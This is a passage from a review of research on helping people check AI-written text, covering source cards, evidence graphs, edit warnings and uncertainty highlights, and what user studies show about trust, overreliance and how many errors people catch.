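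With source highlights, people who trusted the AI more also tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail this relationship almost disappeared (0.06). Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards made people's reliance on the AI depend less on their trust in it. That may be right, but with 26 people and 66 correlations per interface, the difference could be due to chance.

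The layout may be a simpler explanation. The cards covered the assistant's answers in the chat, but not the draft that participants were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, a participant had to ask the assistant about it, compare the answer with the cards and go back to the draft. A participant could lose trust in the assistant while doing this without learning which sentences in the draft were wrong.

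The participants also had little to gain from checking. They were unpaid volunteers working on unfamiliar papers, and nobody was going to use the edited texts. One wrote that the AI's information was probably "close enough to complete the task at hand". If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, we would expect them to edit lightly under these conditions. Researchers working on their own papers would have more reason to read the cards, though they might need them less.

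### Showing the evidence before the answer

PaperTrail's users could read an answer without ever looking at the cards. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tried to change that by showing the evidence first. It answers questions using FoodAtlas, a knowledge graph that software built from more than 155,000 scientific papers. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. For example, one link records that oat bran contains linoleic acid, and another that linoleic acid is negatively correlated with high cholesterol.

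An answer built from these links can be wrong if the model misstates the links it retrieved, the system retrieves the wrong links, or a link misrepresents the original paper.

The researchers first ran a small study of a simpler interface, with a chat window next to two tables. One table listed the foods, chemicals and diseases the system had recognised, and the other listed the links it had retrieved. Five graduate students, two in food science and three in computer science, used it to answer questions such as which foods are bad for edema (swelling caused by trapped fluid).

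The researchers had set up the system to make mistakes. It sometimes matched a name to the wrong database entry, swapped positive and negative correlations, and mixed up the answers to different parts of a question. They warned the students that answers might contain errors.

Students often read the answer first and then looked in the tables for rows that agreed with it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information", and another skipped the check when an answer matched expectations. Some also wrongly assumed that the rows were ordered by relevance. The tables made it hard to follow a chain from a food to a chemical to a disease, because its links could be many rows apart.

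The study showed that people can have the evidence in view and still use it mainly to confirm what they have just read. It did not measure a detection rate, because the number of errors varied between sessions.

VArify therefore withholds the answer until the user has seen a short summary of the retrieved evidence and ticked a box to confirm that they have reviewed it and checked the graph for errors. The graph sits beside the chat and arranges diseases, chemicals and foods in three columns, with lines for the links between them. To limit clutter, it starts with broad groups that the user can open. Clicking a food, chemical or disease named in the answer highlights it in the graph, and opening a link shows the sentence from the original paper. The user can also correct a wrong match and have the system answer again.

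Six food-science researchers then tried VArify on three questions while thinking aloud. One noticed that the system had matched "heart disease" to the narrower "pulmonary heart disease", corrected it and got more relevant evidence. The same person doubted a link between blueberries and curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The link came from a sentence about an experiment in which scientists injected curcumin into blueberries, so the database would have supported an answer that wrongly listed curcumin as an ingredient of blueberries.

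Both discoveries depended on the researcher's knowledge of the subject. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader gets no signal about relevant information that the system did not retrieve and the reader does not already know. PaperTrail's red cards reduce this problem only for papers in its collection.

The delay had mixed results. One participant looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box, as intended, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The language model that writes the summary can leave out or distort evidence, and readers who trust the summary may look less closely at the diagram.

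In this second study, the researchers recorded what participants did and said, and asked them to rate how much they had tried to verify answers and how able they felt to do so. The researchers planted no errors, did not compare VArify with another interface, and did not measure time or workload. They do not claim that VArify improves checking or reduces overreliance.

### A warning before new information goes in

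An older system, InkSync, puts the check in the document itself, when the writer is deciding whether to accept a change. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests small edits that the writer can accept or dismiss.

When GPT-4 suggests an edit, it also indicates whether the edit adds new information to the document. If it does, the menu with the "accept" and "dismiss" buttons warns that the edit contains new, unverified information and adds a "verify" button. Clicking this button brings up a few suggested web searches, each of which opens in a browser tab. After reading the results, the writer can mark the information as verified, incorrect or uncertain, and then decides whether to accept the edit.

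The warning means that the information is new, not that it is doubtful. The researchers reasoned that a model might be able to identify new information even when it can't determine whether that information is true. When they labelled 200 suggested edits by hand, their labels matched GPT-4's in 97.5% of cases. Corrections to grammar or tone get no warning, so the writer has fewer edits to check.

To test this, 35 participants edited emails from a fictional travel agency, adding suggestions for trips to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers chose these destinations because participants were unlikely to know much about them. They instructed GPT-4 to include subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants edited one email without the warnings and another with them, spending about five minutes on each.

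| Average per email | Without warnings | With warnings and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

With the warnings, participants kept out 44% of inaccurate edits, nearly twice the share without them. The difference was significant, but they still accepted more than half. The number accepted fell by about 26%, from 2.3 to 1.7 per email. The paper's introduction gives this reduction as 44%, which is instead the share kept out.

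Participants started about two checks per email, for an average of 6.2 suggestions. A check took 44 seconds on average, so two would take about a minute and a half of a five-minute session. This is slower than hovering over an evidence link because InkSync offers searches instead of a source span.

There are two reasons for caution about the improvement. Laban and colleagues list the session without warnings first and do not mention varying the order. If everyone did that session first, seeing errors in it may have made participants more suspicious in the second. The paper also does not report how many accurate edits participants accepted, so they may have rejected more suggestions of every kind.

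Errors were also unusually common. In an earlier study, which used the same editor but no planted errors or warnings, the researchers found major factual errors in 12% of the finished emails, though they may have missed some.

Even so, InkSync's result is more encouraging than PaperTrail's, and its design may explain why. Each warning concerned one small edit that the writer was about to accept or reject, so the result of a check led directly to a decision. InkSync also had a safer default, because suggested edits stayed out unless the writer accepted them, whereas in PaperTrail any errors in the AI's draft stayed unless the user fixed them. But the comparison is rough, because the InkSync study compared it with an editor that offered no help with checking, and short travel emails are much easier to verify than a comparison of four technical papers.

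InkSync also keeps track of AI-written text after the writer accepts it. A second person can see all of this text in a separate view, with new information in yellow and other changes in grey, and check each part. In a final task, participants reviewed emails edited in the earlier sessions. When the writer had used the warnings, the writer and reviewer together caught 73% of the inaccurate edits. If the reviewed emails were typical, the reviewers caught about half of the errors that the writers had missed. Unlike the writers, the reviewers had no email to finish and could spend the whole five minutes checking.

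## Marks on doubtful phrases: factuality colours and uncertainty highlights

An evidence link makes a claim quicker to check, but the reader still has to decide which claims to check. Flags are meant to help with this. A program scores each word or phrase in an answer, and the interface colours the doubtful ones so that the reader can check them first. This saves effort only if the coloured phrases are wrong much more often than the rest.

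### Where the scores come from

The cheapest score uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A low probability for the token it chose suggests hesitation. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability of the word's tokens).

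If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log probability is −0.34 and the uncertainty is 0.29.

Uncertainty highlights can mark a word only because the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways. For example, a model writing about the clinic might give "fell", "dropped" and "declined" a one-in-three chance each, although all three say that the wait got shorter. Each word then has a log probability of −1.1. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) coloured tokens strong red below −1 and pink below −0.5, so "fell" would be strong red. A false word would have no colour if the model gave it a high probability in that context.

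A second kind of score compares repeated answers to the same question. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The year should be 1903. To score a claim like this, they have the model answer 20 more times with some randomness. Another model then judges whether each new answer supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it:

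score = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers).

If 13 answers gave a different year, three gave 1901 and four gave none, the score for "1901" would be 13/16, or 0.81. The paper's illustration shows that score for "1901" and only 0.08 for "Polish physicist". A single score for the whole sentence would be 0.52, and the reader couldn't tell from it which phrase to check.

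Generating 20 extra answers takes a lot of computation. SpanUQ is a small program that learns to predict the agreement score from the model's internal activations while the model writes a single answer. It adds less than 3% to the model's running time, but it needs access to those activations, which companies with closed models don't normally give outsiders.

Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all 20 answers gave the false year 1901, it would score 0/20, the lowest possible level of doubt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot detect such errors. Five annotators judged 2,000 of the phrases and found that 5.8% of those in the lowest range of scores were false. Disagreement doesn't prove that a phrase is wrong, since 22.3% of the phrases with high scores were correct.

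The third kind of score, a factuality score, measures how well a source supports the answer. It can catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the source has the right information. But a misleading figure copied from the clinic's report would still get a good score, because the report supports it.

### How many errors the scores find

Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' judgments to test how well different scores pick out false phrases in answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model. Overall, 18.6% of the phrases were false. When they set aside the 20% of phrases with the highest SpanUQ scores, 10.5% of the rest were false.

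Of every 1,000 phrases, 186 are false. SpanUQ leaves 800 phrases unflagged, including 84 of the false ones, so it flags the other 102, or 55% of the errors. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and scores. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and stated confidence is the model's own rating of its answer.

| Share of phrases flagged | Errors flagged by SpanUQ | Errors flagged by token entropy | Errors flagged by stated confidence | Errors flagged at random |
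|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| 40% | 75% | 58% | 52% | 40% |
| 60% | 86% | 75% | 71% | 60% |

Token entropy and stated confidence, which are the easiest to add to a product, are not much better than chance.

Detectors that compare text with evidence also miss errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked false or unsupported phrases in 6,461 texts, including answers, summaries, biographies and translations. GPT-5 mini, prompted to reason before marking phrases, found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked errors (74.9%).

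"At least partly" is a lenient standard, because one shared word is enough. On average, the model's marks were 23 words longer than the annotators' when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. A reader who sees a whole sentence in red still has to work out which part is wrong.

However, GPT-5.4 sorted the 2,524 errors that GPT-5 mini had missed and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Leaving those out would raise the share found to about 89%. That figure is probably too high, since nobody looked for labelling mistakes among the errors that GPT-5 mini did find. No expert checked GPT-5.4's sorting either, and two models from the same company may overlook the same things.

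The remaining misses were mostly overgeneralisations and unsupported details, like the "because" in the clinic answer.

Detectors can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. One trained on the RAGTruth dataset had an F1 score of 0.84 on summaries from that dataset but only 0.32 on summaries from another, FaithBench. (F1 combines the share of marked words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are marked, and its maximum is 1.) GPT-5 mini's scores varied less between tasks. A product may therefore flag errors reliably in one kind of document and poorly in another while showing the same colours in both.

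### An answer with 40 claims

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, four of them false. A detector flags three of the false claims and 10% of the 36 true ones.

| | Flagged | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 1 |
| True claims | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 33.4 |
| Share that is false | 45% | 3% |

A reader who checks only the flagged claims checks about seven instead of 40. If each check takes two minutes and is always correct, the reader spends about 13 minutes instead of 80 and finds three of the four errors. The fourth is among the roughly 33 unmarked claims.

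Whether the flags help depends on how many claims the reader would have checked without them. Someone who would have checked seven claims at random would have found 0.7 errors on average, so the flags are a large improvement, but someone who would have checked all 40 now misses an error. The detector flags three quarters of the errors, so if checks are perfect, anyone who would otherwise have checked fewer than three quarters of the claims will find more errors with the flags.

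This detector is better than SpanUQ. To flag three quarters of the errors, SpanUQ also had to flag about 32% of the true phrases. At that rate, the reader would have to check about 15 claims, only three of which would be false.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve. If only one of the 40 claims is false, the detector in the example flags it 75% of the time and also flags 3.9 true claims on average, so about five out of six flags are false alarms. People may learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Bo and colleagues raise this problem, known as alarm fatigue, about standing disclaimers.

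### Colours that raise trust

Several studies asked people what they thought of the colours. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a Wikipedia passage. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a 2003 documentary, while the passage described it as a 2002 comedy.

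Participants first saw the answer without colours, then with several designs. Some coloured every phrase on a scale from red (contradicts the source) to green (agrees with it), and others coloured only the doubtful phrases. Each design also had a version that scored single words or terms. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment again along with a second one, in which another 104 IBM employees saw an answer to a medical or human resources question. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

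| Design | First experiment: trust | First experiment: ease of checking | Second experiment: trust | Second experiment: ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 | 3.67 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 4.53 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| Every word coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 | 3.34 | 4.23 |
| Doubtful words coloured | 3.49 | 4.88 | 3.18 | 4.44 |

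Colouring every phrase was the favourite design and significantly raised trust in both experiments, but it made checking seem significantly easier only in the first. Colouring every word made checking seem easier in the first experiment and harder in the second, where the answers had more coloured words. Putting a number on every word scored worst for ease of checking in the second experiment (3.57).

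Neither experiment measured how many errors people caught. The scores were also unrealistically accurate. In the first experiment the researchers set them by hand, and in the second a program set them by comparing the altered answer with the correct original, which a real detector would not have.

People trusted the AI more when the colours revealed its mistakes. They were rating the system that had produced the answer, and may have given it credit for pointing out its own errors. Do and colleagues also found that trust rose among people who had initially thought the answer inaccurate, but fell among those who had thought it accurate. They suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. This is plausible, but only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had initially thought the answer accurate. People who give an unusually high or low first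 rating also tend to give a more average one the next time, whatever they see in between.

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports another study, which recorded behaviour as well as opinions. In it, 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with each of two versions. Both had numbered citation badges, but one also underlined the quotations in colour, using green for a close match with the source, yellow for a partial match and red for little match. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at that point.

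Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines, while perceived ease of checking hardly changed. Hovers over citations rose sixfold, from 3.5 per person to 21.4, but about 95% of these were on the underlines, which the ordinary version didn't have. Hovers over the badges fell to about 1.2 per person. Some of the increase may come from the mouse just crossing long stretches of underlined text.

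Yellow and red underlines received 3.2 hovers each and green ones 0.9 among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, so the colours seem to have drawn attention to the doubtful quotations. People opened 2.6 sources with the underlines and 1.8 without, but this difference could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues say they did not measure whether participants detected errors. The researchers later checked the 84 yellow and red quotations and confirmed problems in 79, including 37 fabrications, so the flags were rarely false alarms. They did not check the other 1,256 quotations, so the number of errors under green underlines is unknown. A close match can't show that a quotation supports the claim beside it, yet one participant said that seeing a score of 100% increased trust.

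### Colours and decisions

Experiments that record decisions can show whether highlights lead people to reject more wrong answers. In 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues tested colours based on token probability in an AI search tool for comparing products. Bo and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such highlights reduce overreliance when people search for information. Microsoft's design guidance page *Uncertainty highlighting* also uses it as an example. However, the page warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their product's users.

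Bo and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 400 recruits, of whom they excluded three. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence reminding the reader to verify the information.
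- **Highlights:** red and pink marks on low-probability tokens.
- **Implicit answer:** an argument for an answer that never states which option it supports.

The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Rejecting advice means not switching to the recommended answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Bad advice rejected (H) | Good advice rejected (F) | d-prime | Criterion |
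|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlights | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

With highlights, people rejected significantly more bad advice, up from 44% to 62%. They also seem to have rejected more good advice, up from 34% to 48%, although that difference was not significant. They became more suspicious of all the advice (the criterion, their threshold for rejecting it, fell), with little sign that they got better at telling good from bad (d-prime hardly changed).

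The plain disclaimer did best and was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. But each d-prime has a margin of error of about 0.4 because there were so few decisions per group, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The disclaimer brought no such improvement on the jars.

Highlights had a similar drawback on the jar estimates, where people who saw them fully adopted good advice 30% of the time, compared with 47% for plain advice. Highlighted advice also took longer to read and seemed less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

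Villavicencio and colleagues found the opposite shift. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree and none in medical jobs, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. All could open links in the answer or search the web. The four groups of 48 saw the same answers with different amounts of detail about uncertainty:

- no scores;
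- one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar;
- a score for each reasoning step, shown in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer;
- a shade of red on each word, with a slider to hide the less uncertain ones.

| Uncertainty shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (H) | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 52.8% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Whole answer | 76.8% | 43.7% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
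| Reasoning steps | 81.6% | 49.4% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Words | 88.1% | 41.7% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. They did better when it was right, but rejected only 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 53% for people who saw no scores. D-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was almost the same, so the colours seem to have made people readier to accept answers without improving their judgement. The evidence is limited, because the effect on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

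People who saw scores for reasoning steps opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores. They also searched the web less and were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, which would make outside evidence seem unnecessary. In the study by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, participants who saw explanations similarly opened less of the evidence.

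### Why the results differ

Token highlights made people more suspicious in one experiment and more accepting in the other. One likely reason is that people saw the AI's answer at different points. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants had already chosen an answer when they saw the advice, so a red mark gave them a reason to keep their own. On the medical questions, people saw the AI's answer before giving theirs, and few would already have had one in mind.

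The amount of red may also matter. Bo and colleagues chose thresholds that produced a visible number of marks and reminded participants on every page what the colours meant. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, including cases where the model was confident and wrong. A wrong answer with little red on it could look as if it had passed a test. The experiments did not vary these features separately, so these explanations are guesses.

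Neither experiment gave people an easy way to resolve a doubt. The participants who answered logic questions had only the advice, because the researchers asked them not to consult other sources. The medical participants had links and a search engine, but they found the material hard. One reported verifying carefully and being very confident, yet got only half of the questions right. In the experiment by Law and colleagues, by contrast, the perfect red marks appeared with the calculation that showed what was wrong.

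Participants in both experiments also judged whole answers. In a longer answer with many claims, a mark could help a reader reject one claim and keep the rest, but neither experiment tested this.

### What readers make of unmarked text

In the 40-claim example, an unmarked claim has a 3% chance of being false, down from 10% before the program ran. Readers can reasonably check such claims less, but some are still worth checking. If the losses from errors and the catch rate are the same as in the earlier 20-claim example, a check is worth 3.6 minutes for an important unmarked claim and about 22 seconds for a minor one. A reader who needs two minutes per check would therefore check only the important ones.

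Readers may not reason this way, particularly if they don't know how many errors the program misses. Zhang and colleagues list overreliance on unflagged phrases among the risks of their method, and Huang and Lane warn that missed errors may seem reliable. In the medical experiment, people who saw coloured words accepted more of the wrong answers, which fits this concern. But some participants took the colours as a warning. One said, "When there was a lot of red-marked words… I wanted to double check." Others found the colours distracting.

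The meaning of an unmarked phrase also depends on the design. One design that Do and colleagues tested colours only phrases with a factuality score below 0.5, so a phrase that scores 0.51 looks the same as one that scores 0.99. Colouring every phrase shows the difference, but it also marks in green any error that the program misses, which may reassure readers more than no colour at all.

In other products, unmarked text may never have been checked, so the lack of a mark is not a sign of approval. In 2023, Google added a "double-check" button to its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, that runs a web search on the statements in an answer. Green marks a statement for which the search found similar content, and orange marks one for which it found different content or nothing relevant. The rest stays unmarked, either because there is too little information to evaluate it or because it doesn't state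 a fact. Green shows only that similar content exists on the web, which can also be true of a popular misconception.

None of the experiments described here measured false reassurance directly. To do so, researchers could put the same errors in two copies of an answer, then flag only some of the errors in one copy and nothing in the other. If readers caught the unflagged errors less often in the flagged copy than in the plain one, the difference would measure false reassurance. Researchers could then weigh it against the extra errors readers caught where the flags were right.
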